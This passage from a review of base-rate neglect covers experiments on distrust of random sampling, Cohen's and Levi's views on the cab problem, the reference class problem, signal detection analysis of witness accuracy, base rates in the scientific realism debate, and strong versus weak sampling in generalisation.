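Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the shortfall by taking each answer from the 70% group and working out what the same student should have said if 30% were engineers. For example, a student who answered 70% must have found the description uninformative and should have answered 30% in the other group. They then compared the average of these predictions with the 30% group's actual answers. The index is the effect of the base rate divided by the sum of that effect and the shortfall, so it is 0 for someone who ignores the base rate and 1 for someone who follows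 Bayes' rule.

The base rate had a larger effect for five of the six descriptions when students drew the descriptions themselves, and the overall increase was statistically significant. The effect rose most for Dick, from 1.2 points to 17.8, and fell only for Klaus, a lawyer, from 13 points to 8. Even so, students who drew Dick's description from an urn in which 30% of the descriptions were of engineers put the chance that he was an engineer at 56% on average. If the description carries no information, they should have said 30%.

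Even the students who only read about the draw used the base rate more than the Americans in 1973, whose answers differed by 5 points between the two base rates. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to their own descriptions being less stereotyped, which lets the base rate affect the answer more. If a description is 1.75 times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, the correct probability that the person is an engineer is 43% when 30% of the group are engineers and 80% when 70% are. If the description is about 32 times as likely for an engineer, the correct probabilities are 93% and 99%, so even a perfect reasoner's answers would differ by only 6 points.

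To make sure that every student judged the same six descriptions, the experimenters put ten copies of one description into each urn. No student could notice, since each drew only once from any urn. Within each urn, the sheets marked E and the sheets marked L carried identical text, so the chance that a sheet had an E on the back was exactly 30% or 70% whichever description was on the front, even Jack's. The sampling story was therefore as false as it had been in 1973, and the two groups of students differed in how much reason they had to believe it.

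Besides having reason to believe the story, students who used the urn had just seen the ten letters laid out in front of them, and they took part alone, while the others worked in small groups. Gigerenzer and colleagues themselves explain the result by attention. They think watching the draw leads people to see the task as one that starts from a base rate, whereas a stereotyped description gets them thinking about hobbies and political opinions, and they keep doing so when they read the next description.

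They found some support for this in the order of the descriptions. Among students who only read about the draw, those who read Dick's description first seemed to use the base rate, while those who read it later did not. The comparison was made after the fact, had only four students per group, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). An order effect would, however, explain why earlier experiments got different results for Dick, since people used the base rate most in the one that showed them no other description. Distrust could produce the same pattern if a series of stereotyped descriptions makes people suspicious.

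Afterwards the students explained how they had reached their answers. In both groups the most common method, reported by about 41%, was to compare the description with their idea of an engineer or a lawyer and to consider the base rate only if that didn't settle the matter. Among students who read about the draw, 26% relied on resemblance alone, compared with 14% of those who made the draw themselves. None of the five main methods that Gigerenzer and colleagues identified involved doubting that the draw was random.

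Their second experiment used football matches instead of an urn. In it, 48 students answered questions about the Bundesliga, the top German league. In a typical question, they read that a team had won 10 of its 34 games in a season and that the researchers had picked some of the 34 at random. In one of the games picked, the team was leading 2–1 at half-time, and the students had to judge how likely it was that this game was one of the 10 wins. Each student answered 12 such questions, which covered four season records and had the team one goal ahead, level or one goal behind at half-time.

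The median answers fit Bayes' rule well if a one-goal lead has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a level score gives no information about the result. For the team with 10 wins, a one-goal lead raises the probability of a win from a prior of 29% to 45%. No student ignored the season record. People may infer that a number matters when they see it vary, so Gigerenzer and colleagues gave another 144 students only one season record each, and they used it too. The students did underrate the half-time score. In the 306 games of the 1985–86 season, a one-goal lead had a likelihood ratio of about 3, and being a goal behind was even stronger evidence against a win.

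This result counts against the idea that people must see a random draw to believe in it, because here they had only the researchers' word. The football problem differs from the engineer–lawyer problem in several ways that could explain the better performance. Fans regularly revise their expectations at half-time, there is no stereotype to match, and the season record reflects how good the team is, so people can see it as a cause of the result. The account of the sampling is also more believable, since picking games from a season's results is easy and there is little reason to lie about it.

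### Old samples, distant samples and other people's samples

A person can also doubt the base rate itself. Welsh and Navarro tested this by asking 20 students and members of the public to imagine surveying an alien planet. In one scenario, the participant's team has recently observed 200 predators at the same location and found that 50 (25%) are dangerous to humans. This week the participant has observed 4 more, of which 3 (75%) are dangerous. The participant must estimate what share of the area's predators are dangerous.

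In half of the scenarios, people had good reason to trust the earlier sample because it was recent and local and they had collected it themselves. In the other half, it was old and came from somewhere else, and someone else had collected it. The earlier sample had 20 or 200 observations, and the new one had 4, 8 or 12. The earlier rate was 25% or 75%, and the new sample showed the opposite. Every participant answered all 24 resulting scenarios.

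Welsh and Navarro describe the answers with a weighted average:

estimate = (*t*·*r*₀·*n*₀ + *r*₁·*n*₁) / (*t*·*n*₀ + *n*₁)

Here *n*₀ and *r*₀ are the size and rate of the earlier sample, and *n*₁ and *r*₁ are those of the new one. The trust weight *t* is the number of new observations that one old observation is worth. With *t* = 1, the formula pools the two samples. If there are 20 earlier observations at 25% and 4 new ones at 75%, pooling gives 8 cases out of 24, or 33%. With *t* = 0.25, the 20 old observations count as 5, and the estimate is 4.25 out of 9, or 47%.

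The fitted trust weights for the untrustworthy sample were 0.25 when its rate was 25% and 0.23 when it was 75%. For the trustworthy sample they were 0.94 and 1.41. A weight above 1 would mean that people valued an old observation more than a new one, and Welsh and Navarro suspect the 1.41 comes from forcing one model onto all the scenarios. Still, in all 12 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the cover story, the average answer was closer to the pooled rate when the earlier sample was trustworthy.

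The 47% is only an illustration, because Welsh and Navarro fitted the weights together with a second distortion. People judged sample size on a roughly logarithmic scale, so 4 new observations counted as nearly 8 when 20 old ones counted as 20. With that figure, the formula gives about 40% for the trustworthy sample and 55% for the other. So even with hardly any distrust, people's estimates would be some way above 33%, because they overweight a small new sample. The cover story accounts for the rest of the shift.

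A second experiment, with the same 20 people, separated the three reasons for doubt. The earlier sample was now always 15 out of 20, and the new one was always 1 out of 4.

| Reason to doubt the earlier sample | Fitted trust weight |
| --- | --- |
| Different location | 0.34 |
| Old data | 0.63 |
| Collected by someone else | 0.62 |

The weights multiply, so when all three reasons apply, *t* is about 0.13 and 20 old observations are worth fewer than 3 new ones. In the fitted model, this lowers the estimate from about 65% to 43%. It makes sense that location matters most, since animals on another continent may be different, while a stranger's count is usually still informative.

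These experiments show that people can discount a base rate in an orderly way when they have reasons to, but the evidence is thin. There were only 20 participants, and the analysis of the first experiment leaves out six whose answers fell outside the range between the two rates, perhaps because they saw a trend. Everyone also saw trustworthy and untrustworthy samples side by side, which Welsh and Navarro admit is a heavy-handed way of pointing out the difference. They leave it to further research to establish whether people trust the base rates in the classic problems, which give no hints either way. In the longer 2012 version, they present experiments in which neglecting the base rate is often the right strategy. Evidence that people discount base rates in this way does not settle whether doing so is right in principle.

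It is also unclear how the formula would apply to the cab problem. Someone who distrusts the old sample on the alien planet can use a new sample of the same kind, but someone who distrusts the register of cabs has only a witness, who says nothing about how many Green cabs there are. Setting *t* to zero in the cab problem would leave the person with no prior, and they would have to get one from another source.

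People also adjust, from an early age, for how far they trust the witness. Gualtieri, Buchsbaum and Denison (2019), in *Exploring Information Use in Children's Decision-Making*, turned the cab problem into a story for four- and five-year-olds. Ten dogs are in a park, for example eight with blue collars and two with yellow ones. One runs off with a blanket over its collar, and a girl says that the collar was yellow. The day before, she had named the colour of six dogs and got either five or three right. Of the 40 children who heard about the accurate girl, 85% agreed with her, compared with 35% of the 40 who heard about the inaccurate one.

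Gualtieri and colleagues interpret the 85% as base-rate neglect, since a Bayesian would give yellow a probability of only 56%. But the children had to name one colour, and a child who weighed both pieces of information perfectly and chose the likelier colour would have agreed with the accurate girl every time. The 35% is the clearer finding. When a girl is right half the time, her answer gives no information about which of two colours is correct, and most children chose the colour of most of the dogs instead. The experiment varied how reliable the girl was but gave the children no reason to doubt the count of dogs, so it cannot show whether they would discount a base rate.

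### Taking the experimenter at their word

People might also neglect a base rate because they trust the experimenter. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as is needed and no more. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, argues that participants bring these expectations into the laboratory and rely on them even more there, because they usually can't ask what a question means. If an experimenter gives them a description of Jack, they assume it is of some use.

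The 1973 study also gave participants reason to conclude that the task was about judging people's characters. They read that psychologists had based the descriptions on interviews and personality tests, that a panel of experts had done the same task very accurately, and that they would earn a bonus for coming close to the experts' answers. They then judged five descriptions while the base rate stayed the same.

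Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, tested this on 44 students visiting an open house at the University of Heidelberg. All the students read the same description of Hans K., a German version of Jack, and a base rate of 30% engineers. Some read that a person had written the description, and others that a computer had drawn its sentences at random from a file about him. The instructions also presented the task as either psychology or statistics, by changing who was said to have compiled the information and which experts were said to be good at the task.

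| | Written by a person | Drawn by a computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology problem | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics problem | 55% | 74% |

In the psychology version, the average estimate of the probability that Hans was an engineer fell from 76% to 40% when the sentences came from a computer, which nobody expects to provide relevant information. In the statistics version the estimate rose, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking about statistics regard a random sample as representative and therefore informative.

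The implications for base rates are less clear, because every student had the same one. Someone who used the 30% in full would answer 76% if the description seemed 7.4 times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, and 40% if it seemed 1.6 times as likely. The computer may therefore have changed only the weight the students gave the description, not the weight they gave the base rate. The random draw of sentences also concerns how the evidence reached the students, not how Hans was chosen.

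A second experiment, with 48 students in Illinois, tested the effect of changing one piece of information while keeping the other fixed. All the students judged how likely Jack was to be an engineer if he came from a group with 30% engineers. The average answer was 73% among students who had first judged Dick, 62% among those who judged only Jack, and 51% among those who had first judged Jack with a base rate of 10%. People seem to think they should respond to whichever piece of information varies. Krosnick, Li and Lehman found in 1990 that people use the base rate more if they read it after the description, and attributed this to conversational conventions. The order matters less in some problems than in others. In Bar-Hillel's cab problems, people still answered 80% when the witness came first.

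The conversational account and the distrust account both attribute some of the neglect to the laboratory setting, but they assume that participants have opposite attitudes. In the first, participants believe what the experimenter tells them and assume that he told them for a reason. In the second, they don't believe that the draw was random. Schwarz and colleagues probed for suspicion at the end of the Heidelberg experiment, and none of the 44 students doubted the cover story, although it was false. A debriefing may well miss milder doubts, but this is one of the few times researchers have asked, and the result suggests that participants trust the experimenter.

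### How much distrust can explain

In 1991 Gigerenzer wrote that base-rate neglect disappears if people do the random drawing themselves. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that his own data contradict this. When participants drew from the urn, their answers still fell short of Bayes' rule for all six descriptions, by 6.5 to 15.5 points. An unpublished study by Griffin and Dukeshire with the same design found considerably larger shortfalls. Grether and the economist Colin Camerer had also found that people underweighted base rates in experiments where they drew the samples themselves, for example numbered balls from a bingo cage. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people generally underweight stated base rates but don't ignore them.

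Gigerenzer dismissed the Tom W. experiment because nobody told the students that Tom had been chosen at random. Kahneman and Tversky replied that their follow-up with other sketches did mention random sampling and produced the same result. This weakens the objection, but only for readers who think a verbal assurance is enough, and Gigerenzer and colleagues had questioned whether it is.

The reply also cites a 1988 experiment by Gluck and Bower in which participants saw every case for themselves, with no assurance that the cases were drawn at random. They diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms and learned after each one whether the patient had a rare disease (25% of cases) or a common one (75%). They then estimated how often patients with a given symptom had the rare disease. According to Kahneman and Tversky, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

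In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objected that Gluck and Bower had themselves described the base rate as underused, not ignored, and that a later replication found no conclusive evidence of systematic neglect. He has a point about the wording, but underuse still counts as neglect for the question here. His larger complaint is that counting the studies in which neglect appears or disappears is unproductive, and that psychologists need models that predict when people will use a base rate. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't answer the evidence from experiments in which people drew the samples and still underweighted the base rate, and his rejoinder doesn't discuss those experiments.

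The urn experiment can be used to estimate roughly how much of the neglect distrust could explain. Suppose distrust were the only cause, so that people follow Bayes' rule if they believe the draw was genuine and otherwise give an answer that doesn't depend on the base rate. The index of base-rate use would then roughly equal the average probability they gave to the draw being genuine. For students who only read about the draw, that probability would be 0.35, which is conceivable. For students who had just pulled the sheet out of the urn themselves, it would be 0.63, which seems too low because they had no way of noticing the trick. Something other than distrust must therefore account for most of the neglect that remained in this second group.

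Measured by the same index, the neglect fell by a little over two fifths, from 0.65 to 0.37, when the students made the draw. If the urn removed all their doubts, doubt about the draw accounts for at most that share of the neglect. The true share is probably smaller, because the urn also drew attention to the proportions. The answers to individual descriptions are also hard to explain by distrust. Among the students who only read about the draw, the index was 0.50 for Thomas, the real engineer, and 0.04 for Dick. A single assurance covered both men, and it would be odd to half believe it for one and almost completely reject it for the other. Dick's bland description might have seemed contrived, but that would not explain why the index was only 0.10 for Heinz, a real lawyer described by a friend.

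The cab problem is different because it doesn't mention a random draw, so people have no assurance to disbelieve. They could still doubt that the cab in the accident was typical of the city's cabs. But they would have just as much reason to doubt it in Bar-Hillel's intercom problem, which uses the same two companies and the same percentages, and the median answer there was 48%, compared with 80% in the cab problem. Some people may have answered near 50% because they trusted neither the base rate nor the intercom figures. Even so, someone who accepted the intercom figures and ignored the base rate because they doubted the cab was typical should have answered 80% in both problems.

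## When a population figure should set the probability of a single case

Doubt about the random draw seems to explain only part of base-rate neglect. It could still justify more of the neglect than it explains, because an answer can be reasonable even if the person reached it for some other reason. Since about 1980 philosophers and psychologists have argued over when the share of a population with some property should set the probability that one member has it. Most of the argument is about the cab problem.

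### Cohen's defence of the 80%

In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) argued that experiments could not show that ordinary people are irrational, because the standards for judging reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's intuitions. He also defended the popular answer to the cab problem. In his view, the witness's accuracy depends on causes such as eyesight and lighting, which the number of cabs each company owns does not affect, so the court should ignore those numbers and give a report of "Green" an 80% probability of being true.

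Bayesians reply that the base rate matters even though it doesn't change how well the witness sees, because it determines how many Blue cabs there are to mistake for Green ones. The same witness is right in 41% of "Green" reports if 15% of the cabs are Green, but in 80% if half are.

Cohen might answer that the 80% should be read as the accuracy of the reports, so that four in five are true whichever colour the witness names. But this is impossible if 15% of the cabs in such accidents are Green. Even if the witness said "Blue" every time, a fifth of those reports would be false, so 20% of the cabs would have to be Green. Any "Green" reports would raise that share.

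In Cohen's other example, a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. Both are equally fatal without treatment, and combining the treatments is dangerous. Doctors have tried a test on equal numbers of A and B patients and found it right 80% of the time. This patient's result is B, but Bayes' rule still gives A a probability of 19/23, or 83%. Cohen accepts that a health administrator who wants to cure as many people as possible should go by the 83%, but he thinks the patient should take the treatment for B, because the patient cares about his own case and not about long-run success.

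Cohen's advice would lead more patients to get the wrong treatment than treating them all for A. Of 2,000 such patients, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test result is B for 380 of the patients with A and 80 of the patients with B. If all 460 follow Cohen's advice and take the treatment for B, 380 get the wrong treatment. If they all take the treatment for A, 80 do. The patient is one of these 460, so unless he knows something that sets him apart from the others, he has the same reason as the administrator to choose the treatment for A.

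The patient might know, for example, that A is common because of polluted wells and that he has never drunk from one. The ratio of 19 to 1 would then be a poor guide to his own chances, and Cohen's conclusion could be right for him. But the reason would be that he needs a different prior, not that a patient can do without one.

### When a base rate is compulsory

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave a better argument against the standard solution in commentaries of 1981 and 1983. The court knows that the cab was in an accident, but not what share of cabs in accidents are Green. If it knew only that somebody had drawn the cab at random from the register, it would have to give Green a probability of 15%. Since it also knows about the accident, it no longer has to use the 15% in the same way.

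Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes *requiring* people to equate a probability with a base rate from *permitting* them to. A court that judges the two companies' accident rates to be about equal may use 15% and arrive at 41%, but a court with no view on the accident rates does not have to. To call an answer of 80% a fallacy, a critic has to show that using the base rate was required, not just sensible.

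Levi also allows for *indeterminate* probabilities, where a person with too little information can have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the court will say only that the prior for Green is somewhere between 10% and 50%. Applying Bayes' rule to each value in the range gives posteriors between 31% and 80%. The popular answer of 80% is then at the very top of what the court could defend, and 41% is well inside the range. If the court refuses to rule out any prior strictly between 0 and 100%, it can't rule out any posterior between them either, so the witness's testimony doesn't narrow the range at all.

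Koehler argues more broadly that psychologists should stop speaking of a base-rate fallacy. He thinks that few tasks clearly fit the Bayesian model, and that researchers should not use it to identify errors without first checking its main assumptions and asking what the decision maker wants and assumes. He adds that base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable.

His complaint about unchecked assumptions is fair for the cab problem and for Tom W., whom nobody described as randomly chosen. It is much weaker for the experiments with urns and bingo cages, where people underweighted base rates they had good reason to trust. If any experiments show an error, these do. In the cab problem, an unchecked assumption prevents a critic from proving that the answer of 80% is wrong, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to think that answer is right.

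Koehler is also right that people can sometimes ignore a base rate without losing accuracy because their other evidence already includes it, as Bar-Hillel had noted. If a doctor has learned from thousands of patients at one clinic that about 30% of those who look like the current patient have pneumonia, adjusting that figure for the clinic's base rate would count the base rate twice.

The point about goals applies mainly to decisions. A doctor may be acting sensibly when she treats a patient who has a 5% chance of having a rare but deadly infection, and someone who saw only the treatment might wrongly infer that she had overlooked how rare the infection is. But participants in the cab problem only have to give a probability, and what they value shouldn't change it.

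A dispute over statistical testing also depends on what the reasoner wants to know. Classical tests control how often a procedure leads to mistakes, but they do not assign a probability to the hypothesis itself. The philosopher Colin Howson argued that anyone who draws conclusions from such tests commits the base-rate fallacy. Deborah Mayo replied that Howson had misunderstood classical theory, and Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, sides with her. Dethier thinks that Peter Achinstein's more refined version of the charge depends on largely undefended assumptions about what we care about when we evaluate a hypothesis. In the cab problem, 80% is a proper answer for someone who wants to know how good the witness is, but the question is about the cab.

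### One person, several rates

Levi's objection is an instance of the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the population whose base rate we apply to an individual, and every individual belongs to many populations with different rates. The logician John Venn illustrated the problem in the nineteenth century with a man named John Smith, whose chance of living to a given age seems to depend on whether we think of him as an Englishman or as a man with a lung disease.

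Suppose Smith is 50, has a chronic lung disease and is a keen long-distance runner, and that an insurer has these invented figures:

| Class | Men on record | Share who lived to 61 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Englishmen aged 50 | 200,000 | 93% |
| Those with the lung disease | 5,000 | 70% |
| Those who run long distances | 8,000 | 97% |
| Those with the disease who run | 12 | 83% (10 men) |

Smith belongs to all four classes. The insurer can't work out the last rate from the two above it, because the 12 men are such a small share of either class that both rates would be almost the same if all 12 had died. The 83% describes the men most like Smith but is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 98%. A class that also matched Smith's job, diet and family history would probably contain nobody else.

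The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that every major interpretation of probability faces a version of this problem, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies. He separates the question of what Smith's probability *is* from the question of which probability should guide the people who deal with him. He answers the first by saying that probabilities are always relative to some condition. Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is an Englishman and another given that he has the disease, but he has no unconditional probability of reaching 61. This doesn't tell the insurer which probability to use in setting the premium.

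Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. When one class contains the other, this rule gives the figure for the narrower class, which here means 70% rather than 93%. It cannot be used to choose between the 70% and the 97%, because neither class contains the other, and it does not specify how many cases make a statistic reliable.

A choice of class is defensible only if the features that define the class bear on the outcome, there are enough recorded cases to estimate the rate, and nothing else the reasoner knows suggests that this individual is atypical of the class. These requirements conflict, because every known peculiarity is a reason to narrow the class and each narrowing leaves fewer cases. Levi raises this trade-off between the precision of a base rate and the detail of the class in his comment on Koehler.

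Statisticians often avoid choosing a single class by giving some weight to both a small class and a larger one. The insurer could count the 70% survival rate for all men with the disease as if it came from 20 cases like Smith's, then add the 12 runners, 10 of whom survived. That gives 14 + 10 survivors out of 32, or 75%. If the insurer thought that running made little difference to men with the disease, it could count the 70% as 100 cases instead, and the estimate would be 71%. To choose between 20 and 100, the insurer must still judge how much the smaller class is likely to differ from the larger one.

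A court could treat the cabs in the same way. The register of cabs is large, but it includes cabs that never leave the garage at night. Records of night-time hit-and-run accidents would describe a more suitable class. Suppose someone identified the company in only six of the recorded accidents, and two of those cabs were Green. If the court treats the register's 15% as equivalent to 20 cases, three of them Green, the prior is 5 out of 26, or 19%, and the witness's report raises the probability to 49%. The court would still need to use these records with care, because they leave out every accident in which no one identified the company, and one company's cabs may be easier to trace.

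### What "80% accurate" takes for granted

The witness's 80% accuracy was also measured on a sample, the cabs in the court's test. Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that accuracy measured with one mix of cabs may not hold with another. His analysis uses signal detection theory, which treats an observer's ability to distinguish two things separately from the observer's readiness to report one of them.

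In the simplest version of the theory, each glimpse of a cab leaves an impression somewhere on a scale from "clearly Blue" to "clearly Green". Impressions of Blue cabs and impressions of Green cabs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The witness says "Green" whenever the impression falls on the Green side of a cut-off. If the cut-off is halfway between the two peaks and the witness gets each colour right 80% of the time, the peaks must be 1.68 standard deviations apart.

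In a test with equal numbers of Green and Blue cabs, a witness makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off halfway between the typical impressions of the two colours. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue, the same cut-off would make the witness right 80% of the time, while someone who always said "Blue" would be right 85% of the time. To make as few mistakes as possible in that city, the witness should say "Green" only if the impression is at least 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from a Green cab as from a Blue one. This moves the cut-off 1.03 standard deviations towards the Green end.

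| In a city with 15% Green cabs | Halfway cut-off | Adjusted cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green cabs called "Green" | 80% | 43% |
| Blue cabs called "Green" | 20% | 3% |
| Correct reports overall | 80% | 89% |
| Probability of Green after a "Green" report | 41% | 71% |
| Probability of Blue after a "Blue" report | 96% | 91% |

A witness who has adjusted their cut-off misses most Green cabs but almost never calls a Blue one Green. The likelihood ratio of a "Green" report therefore rises from 4 to about 14, and the posterior probability that the cab was Green rises to 71%, although the witness's eyesight and the 15% prior are unchanged. The standard solution in effect assumes that the witness uses the same cut-off on the street as in the test.

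Nobody can say whether 71% is closer to the truth than 41% without knowing the mix of cabs in the test and how the witness responds to the mix in the city. If the witness moved the cut-off only half as far, the posterior would be 56%. A witness who badly wanted to name a Green cab might move it the other way. So Birnbaum's analysis weakens the case for 41% as the only correct answer, but it does little to defend the people who answer 80%. They also answer 80% when the witness names the larger company, where the adjusted cut-off gives 91%.

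### Half-trusting the 15%

Back with the original witness, who is right 80% of the time about either colour, we can ask what someone should answer if they only partly trust the base rate. Let *q* be the probability that the 15% applies to this cab, and let *p* be the prior for Green that the person would use if it didn't. The prior is then a weighted average:

prior = *q* × 0.15 + (1 − *q*) × *p*

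With *q* = 0.5 and even odds as the alternative, the prior is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 32.5%. Multiplying the odds by the witness's likelihood ratio of 4 gives

4 × (0.325 / 0.675) = 1.93

which is a probability of 66%. It would be a mistake to average the two posteriors, 41% and 80%, and answer 61%. A "Green" report has a probability of 29% if the base rate applies and 50% if the odds are even. Receiving one is therefore evidence against the base rate, and trust in it falls from 50% to 37%.

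The answer depends as much on the alternative as on the amount of distrust:

| Prior if the 15% doesn't apply | Answer with *q* = 0.5 | Answer with *q* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 31% | 17% |
| 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 30% | 54% | 63% |
| 50% | 66% | 80% |
| 70% | 75% | 90% |

The reason for distrusting the 15% determines whether the answer should be above or below 41%. For example, someone who distrusts it because they suspect that the Green company's drivers are unusually careful should answer less than 41%, and the more they distrust the figure, the lower their answer should be.

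An answer of 80% requires an overall prior of exactly 50%. A person who completely rejects the base rate needs an alternative close to even odds. One who half trusts it needs an alternative of 85%, which means believing that the register, if misleading, has the two companies' shares almost exactly reversed. Above *q* = 0.59, no alternative is high enough, because even certainty that the cab was Green if the base rate doesn't apply would leave the answer below 80%.

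Even odds could be reasonable in some cities. If all the Green cabs work at night and most of the Blue ones don't, there might be 15 of each on the road when the accident happened. But assuming even odds requires a reason like this. People who answer 80% because they don't trust the 15% figure have replaced it with 50%, perhaps without noticing that this is also a claim about which cabs were on the road.

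### Scientific theories as a population

Philosophers of science have had much the same argument about scientific theories, although there is nothing like the cab register for theories. *Scientific realism* is roughly the view that well-confirmed theories are typically close to the truth. Its best-known defence, the no-miracles argument, is that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if those theories were not at least approximately true. In 2000 Howson objected that this commits the base-rate fallacy, because even if false theories rarely succeed, most successful theories could be false if true theories are rare enough.

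Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also flags 5% of healthy people. If 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in every 1,000 will test positive, and only 1 of them will be ill. Success might likewise raise the probability that a theory is true from 0.1% to 2%, which is a large increase but not enough to justify believing the theory.

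Their reconstruction also shows how the argument can assume its conclusion. Suppose that a true theory has a 95% chance of success, a false one has a 5% chance, and current theories succeed 90% of the time. A successful theory is then 99.7% likely to be true. But the first three figures can all be correct only if about 94% of current theories are true.

Checking the 90% would require deciding which theories to count. Magnus and Callender think no one can list, or even fairly sample, all the theories scientists have ever considered. Currently accepted theories are easier to list, but scientists chose them partly for their success. Nearly all of them would be successful whether or not they were true, so success is not evidence of truth within that group. Magnus and Callender conclude that realists wouldn't need the argument if we could find out how many current theories are true, and that otherwise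 the argument has to assume a high base rate, which opponents of realism deny.

Magnus and Callender make the same objection to the pessimistic induction, the main argument on the other side. The philosopher Larry Laudan wrote that for every successful past theory we still accept, he could find half a dozen that we now reject. This suggests that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false too. But all of his examples come from the past, which Magnus and Callender compare to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. Even random draws reveal the contents of the first urn only if both urns have the same mix, and the two sides disagree about whether past and present theories have the same mix of true and false ones.

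Realists have answered in several ways. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realism concerns only "well-established" theories, so it doesn't matter if few theories in general are true. The point about reference classes is sound, but the realist still needs a rate for the narrower class, and if theories count as well established largely because they succeeded, the problem of selection returns. In *The no miracles argument and the base rate*, Henderson (2017) objects that the charge of fallacy assumes, without justification, that a theory is a random draw from a population. She supports the argument for individual theories with a "global" one about science as a whole. According to Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, this global argument takes the success of science as evidence that scientists tend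 to select true theories. Critics reply that this tendency doesn't establish how probable any theory was at the start.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann tried in 2018 to obtain the missing base rate from the success rate of a whole field. Let S mean that a theory succeeds and T that it is approximately true, and suppose that false theories succeed with a probability of at most *k*. Then

P(S) = P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T) ≤ P(T) + *k*

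and so P(T) is at least P(S) − *k*. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 tested theories in a field succeeded and that *k* is 5%. False theories can account for at most about 5 of the successes, so at least 15 of the 100 theories were true, and so were at least 15 of the 20 successful ones. The realist gets a posterior of 75% without assuming a prior.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on the 5% figure. If Laudan is right that six out of seven successful theories are false, about 17 of those 20 successes belonged to false theories, and *k* must be at least 17%. The method also needs an agreed list of tested theories. Nyström reports that Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, doubts that both camps would easily accept the same list, but thinks this approach may still be the best way to advance the debate.

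Even with an agreed list, somebody has to decide whether the next theory is like the earlier ones. Florian Boge imagines moderately successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece, and doubts that their record would give us any reason to trust an unknown forecaster just because she also talks about the weather. We would want to know whether she used similar methods. Nyström argues that Boge's challenges don't undermine the logic of Dawid and Hartmann's argument, and more tested theories would give a more precise success rate. But the rate carries over to a new theory only if that theory resembles the tested ones in the respects that made them succeed. Smith's insurer and the court had to meet the same requirement.

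*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* offers another defence, which is that a person commits the fallacy only with access to the relevant base rate, and in the case of realism we lack it. This may be right about the word "fallacy", but it doesn't supply a prior. If success is 20 times as likely for a true theory as for a false one, the posterior is 2% with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 95% with even odds. A realist who concludes 95% just from how rarely false theories succeed relies on even odds between truth and falsehood, as someone who answers 80% in the cab problem relies on even odds between Green and Blue.

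## What people assume about sampling when they generalise from examples

In the cab problem, people are given a figure for a whole population and must judge one cab. More often, people have seen some cases and must work out what the population is like. A child hears her parents call three animals dogs and has to decide whether the word also covers wolves. A biologist who finds an enzyme in a dozen small birds has to decide which other animals have it. How far they should generalise depends on how the examples were sampled, which they often haven't been told.

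### Strong and weak sampling

Lewis and Frank (2018) illustrate the problem with the word *cabai*. A learner sees several peppers called *cabai*, all of them chili peppers. If the word meant peppers in general, it would be odd for none of them to be a bell pepper, so it probably means chili peppers.

This reasoning assumes *strong sampling*, in which someone draws the examples from within the category the learner is trying to identify. Under *weak sampling*, someone draws items without regard to the category and then labels them. Suppose the learner points at three vegetables at random, all of them chilies, and asks whether each is a cabai. The answer is yes each time, but the examples include no bell peppers only because the learner didn't point at one.

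To put this in numbers, let |X| be the number of items that could turn up and |h| the number in a candidate category *h*. Under strong sampling, each item in the category has a probability of 1/|h| of being the next example. Under weak sampling, each item has a probability of 1/|X|, whatever the category is. Either way, a positive example that lies outside *h* rules *h* out. If *n* independent positive examples all fit both a narrow category *h*₁ and a broad one *h*₂, the likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow one is

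(|h₂| / |h₁|)ⁿ under strong sampling, and 1 under weak sampling.

The first result is the *size principle*. Under strong sampling, each example multiplies the odds of the narrow category over the broad one by the ratio of the broad category's size to the narrow one's. Under weak sampling, these examples don't change the odds, and only a negative example, such as a bell pepper that isn't a cabai, counts against the broad category.

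How examples were chosen can greatly affect which generalisation they support. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, imagine a learner who hears that dogs and wolves both produce a substance called leptine, and believes there are 36 species of canine and 5,000 of mammal. If a teacher picked the two animals from a list of leptine producers, the evidence favours "canines produce leptine" over "mammals produce leptine" by nearly 20,000 to 1. If someone picked the animals at random and then looked up whether they produce leptine, the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

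### Between the two

Real examples are often somewhere in between. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012) imagine someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are Australian, two of them are the same brand, and all contain about 4.5% alcohol. Four independent draws from the world's beers would be good evidence that beer is always about that strong. But the second bottle of the same brand adds nothing to the first, and places that serve one of these beers tend to serve the others. So a cautious learner would not be astonished to find a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

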